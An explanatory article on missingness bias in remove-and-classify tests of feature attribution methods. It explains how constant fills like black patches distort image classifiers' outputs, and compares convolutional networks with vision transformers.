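# Missingness bias in remove-and-classify tests of attribution methods

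## What is a feature attribution, and what would make it faithful?

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Developers use attributions to find out whether a classifier relies on a spurious cue, and clinicians can use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, creditors who refuse a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons, and some researchers have proposed using attribution methods to generate them. Attribution methods often disagree, so people who rely on them need a way to test them. One common test removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how fast the classifier fails. On images, removal usually means painting over pixels, and the paint can itself change the output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness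 bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

### From an image to a score for each pixel

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class it has learned. Take a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, an example from Jain and colleagues. The last layer of the network gives every class an unbounded score, the logit, which can be written $S_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities that sum to one:

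$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose that a classifier has only three classes, and that its logits for the photograph are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sofa". The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a change to the photograph lowers the "cat" and "sofa" logits to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.96 although its logit is still 4. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class. An attribution must therefore specify which output it explains, since a pixel can affect the probability of "dog" solely by supporting "cat".

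Let $F$ be the network and $x$ an input with $n$ features. In the most widely used formal definition, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), an attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. In a photograph, the features may be single pixels, square patches or superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels). The scores form a heat map when laid over the photograph.

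### Eight methods

The gradient method measures how sensitive the class score is to a small change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues computed all the gradients in one backward pass through the network and scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient across its colour channels. The method fails where the class score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit even though the output depends only on $x$.

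Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output, which is the motivation for using it on deep networks. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if 0 encodes black, a heat map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

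Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the real photograph, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which is called completeness. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the method gives $x$ the correct score of 1. Pixels that match the baseline still get a score of 0, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

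SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the photograph, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range generally worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches over the image.

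Occlusion is a more direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one portion of the image at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A region counts as important if covering it lowers the class score.

LIME also hides parts of the image, but it hides many at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the photograph into superpixels, grey out random subsets of them and record the class probability each time. They then fit a simple linear model that uses which superpixels were visible to predict the probability, giving more weight to samples close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

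SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features if each pixel is a feature, which gives too many orders to enumerate, so users sample orders or group pixels into larger regions.

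Half of these methods need a fill, meaning a replacement for an absent feature. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline image. According to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), occlusion uses zeros, LIME uses default values for images, and SHAP in its original form averages the output over a distribution of replacement values. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM need no fill. Gradient times input has no explicit fill, though its formula treats zero as the point of comparison. The choice of fill is hard to justify. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that the black image, which is supposed to be neutral, is a statistical outlier to most pretrained models. A researcher who tests one of these methods by removing pixels has to choose a fill again for the test.

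Different attribution methods can rank the same features quite differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. At most one of two conflicting orderings can correctly answer the same question, and the heat maps alone don't show which, if either, is correct.

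### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. On the dog photograph, most people would trust a heat map that highlights the snout over one that highlights scattered pixels on the owner's sleeve. The snout map is more plausible, but it may not be more faithful, because an explanation can have either property without the other. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads it as the grounds for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

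Their argument extends to explanations that demonstrably help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, but the explanations would be unfaithful because the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

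Researchers have often measured plausibility with numbers, which can make it look more objective. One family of scores counts the important pixels inside a region that a person has drawn around the object, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) classes these scores as measures of plausibility. The Pointing Game takes the highest point of the heat map and counts a hit if it lies on the annotated object. Selvaraju and colleagues used the Pointing Game and a bounding-box test, in which Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5 per cent on the network VGG-16, against 61.1 per cent for the gradient method. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM finds objects better than the gradient method does. They treated faithfulness to the model as a separate matter and tested it in its own experiment.

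A bounding box cannot show whether an attribution is faithful, because the box depends only on the image and the label. Two classifiers may both label a photograph "dog", one because of the snout and the other because people in its training pictures usually hold dogs. The box is the same for both, but faithful attributions would differ. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that agreement with human annotations is a good measure only if the classifier relies on human-like features, and often it does not. One of their test cases is a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by whether the background is snow or grass. A faithful heat map for it would highlight the snow and score badly against a box around the animal, while a map that traced the animal would score well and hide the classifier's reliance on the background. Context can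 also be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly in which their method assigns credit to the leaf under the butterfly.

Explanations that look wrong are sometimes valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. Among the words LIME picked out was "Posting", which has no connection with either subject, so a reviewer who scored explanations by common sense would have marked this one down. The training data supported the explanation, though, since the word occurred in 22 per cent of the examples and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism".

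### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has the correct attribution for a deep network, so faithfulness cannot be tested directly by comparing an attribution with it. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this and compared methods by looking at heat maps for 200 randomly chosen images. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that human judges cannot provide the missing standard, because if they understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. The same holds for annotators who might write reference answers in advance.

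There are exceptions. Some researchers build synthetic datasets in which they control the attributes that bias the classifier, and in a linear model anyone can read off the weights. But even knowing a function completely does not always determine the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input, so only changes to it affect the output. The Shapley value gives each variable one half, because the output stays at 0 until both variables have changed from 0 to their input values. Both answers follow from their definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either seems somewhat subjective.

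Faithfulness is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, relative to a stated question. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any simplification loses information, so it is nearly always possible to find an input on which it fails. They ask for measures of when a method is faithful enough to be useful. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) suggests that researchers should not claim faithfulness until someone solves the problem of ground truth. That seems too strict, since it would also rule out evidence that one method is less faithful than another.

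*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, and argues that this definition leaves several choices open. For example, two existing measures can favour different explanations. Sufficiency checks whether the highlighted features alone preserve the score, and comprehensiveness checks whether the score falls when they are removed. Suppose a model gives the whole dog a score of 0.9, the head alone 0.5 and the body alone 0.1. The score is 0.8 when only the head is removed and 0.5 when only the body is removed. Sufficiency then favours an explanation that highlights the head, and comprehensiveness favours one that highlights the body. The paper proves that such reversals occur between these measures,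 so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is rated more faithful.

Both measures assume that if a feature mattered, removing it should change the output. They need no human annotation or known correct attribution, which explains much of their appeal, but they do need a way to remove a feature.

### How a network takes in an image, and what it has seen before

Whether part of an image can be absent depends on the network's architecture. A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid of pixels and computes a value at every position, so every pixel must hold a number. There is no value that means "nothing here", because black and grey are colours too. A researcher who wants to remove the dog's snout has to overwrite it with other pixels.

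A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and processes the tokens with self-attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. Self-attention works on any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete a region entirely by leaving its tokens out of the computation, while the remaining tokens keep their positions. This operation, called token dropping, has no counterpart in a standard convolutional network.

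Overwriting pixels can produce an out-of-distribution input, which is an input unlike those the model was trained on. For many classifiers, a family photograph with a black square over the dog's face is one. A classifier's accuracy on images similar to its training data is weak evidence of how it will behave on such inputs. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score in a removal test may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. They were less concerned about linear models, which are simple enough that removing one feature doesn't cause strange interactions.

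What counts as out-of-distribution varies between networks, even those that learn the same classes. Simonyan and colleagues zeroed out random parts of their training images, so their network had been trained on many blank regions before it was tested. If a network was trained only on intact photographs and its "dog" score falls after someone blacks out the snout, the cause may be the missing snout or the new black square, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

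## How does a remove-and-classify test score an attribution method?

In a remove-and-classify test, a researcher removes features from an input in the order that an attribution ranks them and records how the classifier's output changes. For a single image the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the class to be explained, normally the class it predicts.
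2. Sort the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
3. Remove the top share of the ranking, for example the top 1 per cent of pixels, by putting a fill in their place.
4. Classify the altered image and record the probability of the same class.
5. Remove the next share as well and classify again. Continue until only fill remains, or until the removals reach a preset limit.
6. Plot the probability against the share of features removed and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

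If the test has $K$ equal steps and $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A small area means that the probability fell early, which counts as evidence that the classifier relied on the top-ranked features. The ranking comes from the intact image and stays fixed throughout.

### An example with four features

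Suppose that the photograph of the dog in its owner's arms has only four features: the snout, the ears, a paw and the owner's sleeve. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the intact photograph and 0.1 when fill covers everything. Method A ranks the features snout, ears, paw, sleeve, and removing them in that order gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Method B ranks them the other way round and gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The areas are

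$$\mathrm{AUC}_A = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.65+0.30+0.15+0.10) = 0.30$$

$$\mathrm{AUC}_B = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.85+0.65+0.35+0.15) = 0.50$$

so A wins. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0.1, because every ranking begins with the intact photograph and ends with the same sheet of fill. The methods can differ only in between.

The attribution scores affect the area only through the order in which they rank the features. Method A could give the snout 97 per cent of the credit or 40 per cent, and the area would be the same as long as the order did not change. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, therefore add other measures, one of which removes random subsets of features and correlates each subset's total score with the resulting drop in output.

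### From flipped pixels to Deletion and Insertion

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) first ran the test on handwritten digits, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. To check LRP's scores, they took a network that classified digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy and flipped pixels between black (1) and white (−1). The prediction for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero.

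Flipping pixels can add a stroke to a digit as well as erase one. When Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring blank pixels around a 3, it turned into an 8. They also expected difficulty with photographs, because their pixels have no natural opposite. For example, a grey box may hide a flower but won't hide a grey road.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs and used it to compare attribution methods. They removed squares of 9 by 9 pixels, most relevant first (MoRF), and filled each square with random colours. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages the drop in the class score $f$ over $L$ removals and over all images:

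$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

A higher AOPC is better. In the example, method A scores 0.56 and method B scores 0.40. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) leaves out the starting point and divides by the number of removals, which raises the scores to 0.70 and 0.50 but keeps method A ahead.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They stopped after removing 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, because they were mainly interested in the highest-ranked regions. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. To compare fills, they also reversed the order, removing the least relevant regions first (LeRF), and measured the gap between the two curves. A fill that disrupts the classifier wherever it is placed lowers both curves, so disruption alone should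 not widen the gap. With LRP heat maps, two kinds of random colour gave a much wider gap than an average colour or a blur.

The names Deletion and Insertion come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. RISE is an attribution method that hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel was visible. In the Deletion test, they set pixels to zero in MoRF order and computed the area under the probability curve. In the Insertion test, they started from a blurred copy of the image and restored the original pixels, again with the most relevant first. On ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet-50, the results were:

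| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE itself sets pixels to zero when it computes its maps, so the Deletion test used the same fill as the winning method.

Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a fill can act as false evidence. For example, if the first pixels restored to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may detect a balloon. They used a blur for Insertion because it avoids sharp edges. They rejected it for Deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings, and they wanted to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This is a questionable reason for choosing a fill, because a misleading fill also makes the probability fall quickly, so speed alone doesn't show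 that the fill removes information well.

### Removing or restoring, and in which order

A researcher can remove features or restore them, and can start from either end of the ranking. This gives four variants. In the four-feature example, A wins in all of them:

| Variant | Probabilities for A | Area for A | Area for B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, most relevant first (Deletion) | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Lower |
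| Remove, least relevant first | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Higher |
| Restore, most relevant first (Insertion) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Higher |
| Restore, least relevant first | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Lower |

Only two of the variants are independent if they all use the same fill. Removing the sleeve and the paw from the photograph produces the same image as restoring the snout and the ears to an image made entirely of fill, so LeRF removal produces the same images as Insertion in reverse order. *READ* (2026), which tests attributions for video classifiers, omits LeRF removal for this reason. The two tests are no longer equivalent when they use different fills, as they did in their original versions.

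Deletion and Insertion can disagree about which method is better, because Deletion tests comprehensiveness at every step and Insertion tests sufficiency. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), Deletion therefore favours sharp heat maps that pick out a few decisive regions, while Insertion favours diffuse maps that bring in secondary evidence early. The paper's own method did best on Deletion, and RISE did best on Insertion.

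The same paper prefers Deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas Insertion in its version starts from a black one. This argument is reasonable for the early steps, where a good ranking gets most of its score, but it does not cover the whole curve, since a complete Deletion test also ends with a black image. Some researchers combine the two tests by subtracting one area from the other. Insertion minus Deletion is 0.20 for method A and −0.20 for method B.

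Which direction of change counts as good also depends on what the heat map explains. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) tests some heat maps that show where a classifier lacks evidence. Removing the top-ranked pixels in those maps should make the classifier more confident, so the expected signs are reversed.

### The probability for one image or the accuracy over a dataset

Researchers can plot the class probability for each image as they remove features, then average the curves. Alternatively, they can remove the same share of features from every image in a dataset, following each image's own attribution, and plot the percentage of images that the classifier still gets right.

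Accuracy and the probability of the correct class can give different results. When method A removes the snout, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The image still counts as correct if "cat" now has 0.35, but counts as an error if "cat" has 0.45. Accuracy measures only whether the correct class ranks first, so a single image's score changes abruptly instead of gradually. Accuracy is close to what a user of the classifier would notice, but it needs many images. The probability is more sensitive, but it also falls if the fill raises the logit of another class.

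Measuring accuracy requires the true labels, but a researcher can measure probability without them by tracking whichever class the classifier predicted at the start, as Samek and colleagues did. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also tracks the probability, but includes only images that the classifier classifies correctly when they are intact.

### Random ordering as a control

A low Deletion score is hard to interpret on its own, because removing enough pixels in any order will eventually ruin the prediction. In the scores that Petsiuk and colleagues report, for example, all four attribution methods scored lower on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 in both the Deletion and Insertion tests. A lower score is better on Deletion but worse on Insertion, so the difference probably arises because VGG-16 is less confident than ResNet-50 when part of an image is missing, whatever the attribution.

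For comparison, the researcher also removes features in random order from the same images, with the same classifier and fill, and averages the results over several random orders. If the average area for random orders in the four-feature example is 0.40, method A does 0.10 better than chance and method B does 0.10 worse. Samek and colleagues plotted all their results relative to a random ordering. On one dataset, the gradient method did worse than random. They attributed this to the images, which were unlike the classifier's training data. On photographs closer to the training data, the same method initially did clearly better than random.

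A method can beat a random ordering in one test and lose to it in the other. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) compared methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images, using random numbers as the fill. SHAP's average Deletion score was 0.525, better than the random ordering's 0.571, but its average Insertion score was 0.546, worse than the random ordering's 0.584. Someone who ran only the Deletion test would have concluded that SHAP was informative on these datasets.

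### Current use

The test remains standard. Li and Ting describe Deletion and Insertion as widely adopted, and *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which ranks whole shapes instead of pixels, calls them the standard metrics. However, researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the automatic measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

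Several papers from the second half of 2026 use a mean colour as the fill. Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 attribution methods by Deletion and Insertion in 100 steps. They used the mean colour of the training images partly to avoid black, the usual baseline of Integrated Gradients, and called this choice common practice. *MorphoSHAP* instead fills removed shapes with the same reference value that it used to compute the attribution. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the mean of each colour channel, removes the least relevant pixels first and stops at 90 per cent. Kakati and Puhan (2026) also use a mean colour in the main test of *MambaLIFT*, and report that their method's advantage over an older one depends on that choice.

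Other researchers avoid painting over pixels where the network allows it. *READ* runs its tests twice, once filling the removed regions with the video clip's average colour and once dropping their tokens. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tried several fills on breast MRI scans and found that the fill determined which of its two best methods ranked first. It settled on attention masking, which prevents the network from using the removed regions.

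Because papers use different fills, removal orders, stopping points and outputs, a Deletion score of 0.10 in one paper cannot be compared with a score of 0.12 in another. The meaningful comparisons are between methods within the same test.

### The argument behind the test

The step from a falling curve to a verdict on an attribution method rests on a short argument:

1. **Premise 1:** The most important features carry the evidence that the classifier used.
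2. **Premise 2:** Removing a feature takes away the evidence it carries and changes nothing else.
3. **Conclusion:** The faster the output falls, the better the attribution has ranked the features.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of importance, but it is less simple when features duplicate one another. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either the snout or the ears. Removing only the snout would barely change the probability, even though the classifier used it. The test partly handles this by keeping earlier removals in place, so the probability falls once the ears are removed too. A method that ranks the snout first and the ears last still scores poorly, which seems fair if both mattered equally.

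Premise 2 is the disputed one. It requires removal to be both complete and clean. The grey box on the grey road is not a complete removal, and the flips that turned a 3 into an 8 are not clean. In 2015, Samek and colleagues described a similar ideal, in which a removal destroys information without adding spurious structure, disturbing the image's statistics much or moving the image far from real ones.

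A violation of premise 2 does not always change the winner. If the fill lowered every intermediate probability by the same amount for A and B, A would keep its lead. The winner can change when the fill's effect depends on what it covers. Suppose the classifier mistakes a black patch over the sleeve for a television screen, and B's probabilities become 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. B's area drops from 0.50 to 0.275, and B now beats A, although it still ranks the irrelevant sleeve first and the snout last.

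## How does a constant fill change a classifier's output?

A convolutional network processes a black square the same way it processes a dog's ear, and both affect the prediction. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) separates three effects of painting over an object: the object's content disappears, a new colour appears, and so does the outline of the painted region. A removal test should measure only the loss of content, but the colour and outline also change the prediction, which causes missingness bias.

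### Edges and the patterns they form

Many filters in the early layers of a network respond to sudden changes in brightness. A simple filter of this kind subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On a row of four pixels with brightness 0.6, it gives 0 everywhere. If a researcher blacks out the last two pixels, the row becomes 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0. The filter then gives 0, −0.6, 0, because the blackout has created a strong edge that was not in the photograph.

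No single fill colour avoids edges everywhere in a photograph. Where the brightness is 0.6, a grey fill of 0.45 would produce an edge of −0.15, which is weaker than the −0.6 produced by black. Where the brightness is 0.1, the same grey produces an edge of 0.35 and black one of only −0.1.

Balasubramanian and Feizi saw such an edge inside ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They set the central square of a dog photograph to zero at every layer, and a bright band appeared along the top of the square in the output of the first block of layers. They suggest that the jump to zero triggers edge-sensitive filters. The band disappeared when they continued the surrounding values smoothly into the square, which supports this explanation. With a grey fill, the inside of the square also took on non-zero values after a few layers.

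Later layers combine edges into shapes. One black square may look like a television screen, and dozens of scattered squares look like a crossword. Most of these networks are trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose 1,000 classes include "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". A network trained on it therefore has outputs that respond to such patterns.

This can lower the probability of "dog" even if all the evidence for the dog survives. Take the earlier logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sofa", and add a fourth class, "crossword puzzle", with a logit of 0. The probability of "dog" is 0.83. Now suppose that scattered black patches cover only the background and raise the "crossword puzzle" logit to 5. The "dog" logit is still 4, but its probability falls to

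$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2+e^1+e^5} \approx 0.26$$

In a remove-and-classify test, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had relied on the background.

### Why black, zero and the mean are not neutral

Black became a popular fill partly because it is often encoded as zero. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, setting a feature to zero removes its term exactly. Jain and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for models with additive bias terms and for images that are only partly filled in black. For example, a filter that adds a constant of 0.2 to its weighted sum still outputs 0.2 over a region of zeros.

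The colour produced by setting pixels to zero also depends on the encoding. Zero is black if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but if a developer first subtracts the average colour of the training images, as many do, zero is that average colour, usually a grey.

The dataset mean is arguably a more neutral fill, because the training pixels' differences from it average out to zero. However, an individual grey pixel can still be informative. If a classifier is trained to detect grey boxes, for example, filling a removed square with grey adds a grey box to the image and raises the score. Any other constant colour has the same problem for some task. The problem is milder for ordinary classifiers, but it still exists because grey is also the colour of roads and elephants.

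Constant colours have acted as evidence for a class in real classifiers too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a network that had learned to associate a featureless image border with the class "aeroplane", presumably because aeroplanes are often photographed against an empty sky. Padding the images with a uniform sky blue raised the "aeroplane" score, while padding them with random noise or mirrored image content lowered it. In a Deletion test of this network with a sky-blue fill, removing pixels from an aeroplane photograph could therefore raise its "aeroplane" score.

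A fill can also bias the classifier toward a particular wrong class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the birds in photographs of prairie grouse, ResNet-50 frequently predicted "black grouse". It often classified blacked-out bee-eaters, which are colourful birds, as kites or vultures. In both cases the colour of the fill matched a related class, so accuracy fell further than it would have from losing the bird alone.

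### How often the predictions go wrong

Jain and colleagues measured the size of these effects in the study that named the bias. They took every fifth image from the ImageNet validation set, 10,000 in all, and divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then removed patches step by step, painting them black for ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million). They had trained both networks with random cropping and flipping as the only data augmentation, so the training images contained no artificial patches.

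The patches were removed in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. The salience scores came from the gradients of a ResNet-50 and were used for both networks, so both lost the same patches. However, a patch with a low score may still have been important to the transformer.

For example, ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whichever patches were blacked out, predicting "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". ViT-S predicted "flatworm" in every case but one, when it predicted "sea slug", a similar-looking animal.

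When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, the ResNet's predictions across the whole set concentrated on a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Lost information alone would not explain why the errors favoured these classes.

They summarised the pile-up with the class entropy, which measures how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. If $q_c$ is the share of images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, the class entropy is

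$$H(q) = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

Class entropy measures how evenly a model's predictions are spread across classes. It is 1.39 when four classes each receive a quarter of the predictions, and 0.59 when one class receives 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each. The ResNet's class entropy fell steeply as the black patches accumulated, while the transformer's stayed high.

Some loss of entropy is unavoidable. Once a constant fill completely covers every image, the images are identical, so the classifier predicts the same class for all of them and the entropy is zero. The informative part of the curve is therefore the middle, where much of each photograph is still visible. This part includes the skew towards mazes and crosswords at 50 per cent removal.

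Jain and colleagues also counted how many individual predictions changed. A change is ambiguous when an important patch is removed, because the prediction may have depended on it, so they also removed the least salient patches first. The ResNet's predictions still changed rapidly, whereas the transformer kept its original predictions even after large parts of the image were removed.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's results for another ResNet-50 give a rough idea of how often the fill itself changes a prediction. They compared black patches with a technique that keeps the network from processing the removed region. When they removed the least salient patches first, the share of unchanged predictions, averaged over all amounts of removal, was 0.61 with black patches and 0.74 with their technique. When they removed patches in random order, the shares were 0.19 and 0.61. The patches and photographs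 were the same in each comparison, so the loss of content cannot explain the difference.

The last of Jain and colleagues' three main measurements was how closely the new predictions were related to the original ones. When a dog's face is blacked out, a classifier might reasonably switch to another breed. They therefore scored each changed prediction by its similarity to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, where two dog breeds are much closer than a dog and a maze. By the time 25 per cent of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph, while the transformer's were still related to the original class. The remaining three quarters of each image evidently held enough information for a sensible guess, which the ResNet failed to use.

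### Does the result depend on the set-up?

The main comparison is weakened by changing the network and the removal method together, since transformers might cope better with damaged images. Jain and colleagues checked this by painting black patches on the transformer's images as well. The transformer still did much better than the ResNet on all three measurements, though not as well as with dropped tokens. Part of the gap between the networks is therefore due to the architecture rather than the fill. The rest of the evidence for a fill effect, especially the skew towards mazes, does not depend on this comparison.

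Jain and colleagues also tried other fills. The dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Replacing the patches with a blurred version of the photograph reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blurring also removes the content only partly, since they could still roughly make out the class of an image blurred all over.

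The bias appeared with square patches of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels a side, and also when 50 superpixels, which form no grid, were blacked out. It was weaker for very large patches, perhaps because a few big squares look less like a puzzle. When a region did not line up with the transformer's patches, every token it touched was dropped. The transformer therefore lost slightly more of the image than the ResNet, but was still less affected.

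Several other convolutional networks behaved like ResNet-50, including the smaller ResNet-18, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to cause errors). Jain and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, after enlarging the images to the usual size. The ResNet again changed its predictions sooner than the transformer.

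Jain and colleagues' test on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, is closer to a practical use. The classifier lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a scene. The researchers removed the people from 21,634 images, sparing any area that belonged to another labelled object, and compared the lists of remaining objects before and after. The ResNet's lists changed more than the transformer's. Some change would be legitimate, because a person in a wetsuit is evidence for a surfboard. But a developer using this test to measure how much the ResNet relied on people to recognise surfboards would also be measuring the effect of the black boxes.

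### When random patches do more damage than important ones

Removing random patches should hurt a classifier less than removing the most important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi found the opposite for several networks. They ranked patches with saliency maps from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that marks the pixels relevant to each class, and computed the average accuracy over the whole range of removal:

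| Network | Grey patches in training | Black fill, random order | Black fill, most salient first | Grey fill, random order | Grey fill, most salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.115 | 0.205 | 0.181 | 0.245 |
| DenseNet | No | 0.173 | 0.366 | 0.256 | 0.381 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| MobileNet-v3 | Yes | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.621 | 0.562 |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 0.252 | 0.424 | 0.661 | 0.580 |

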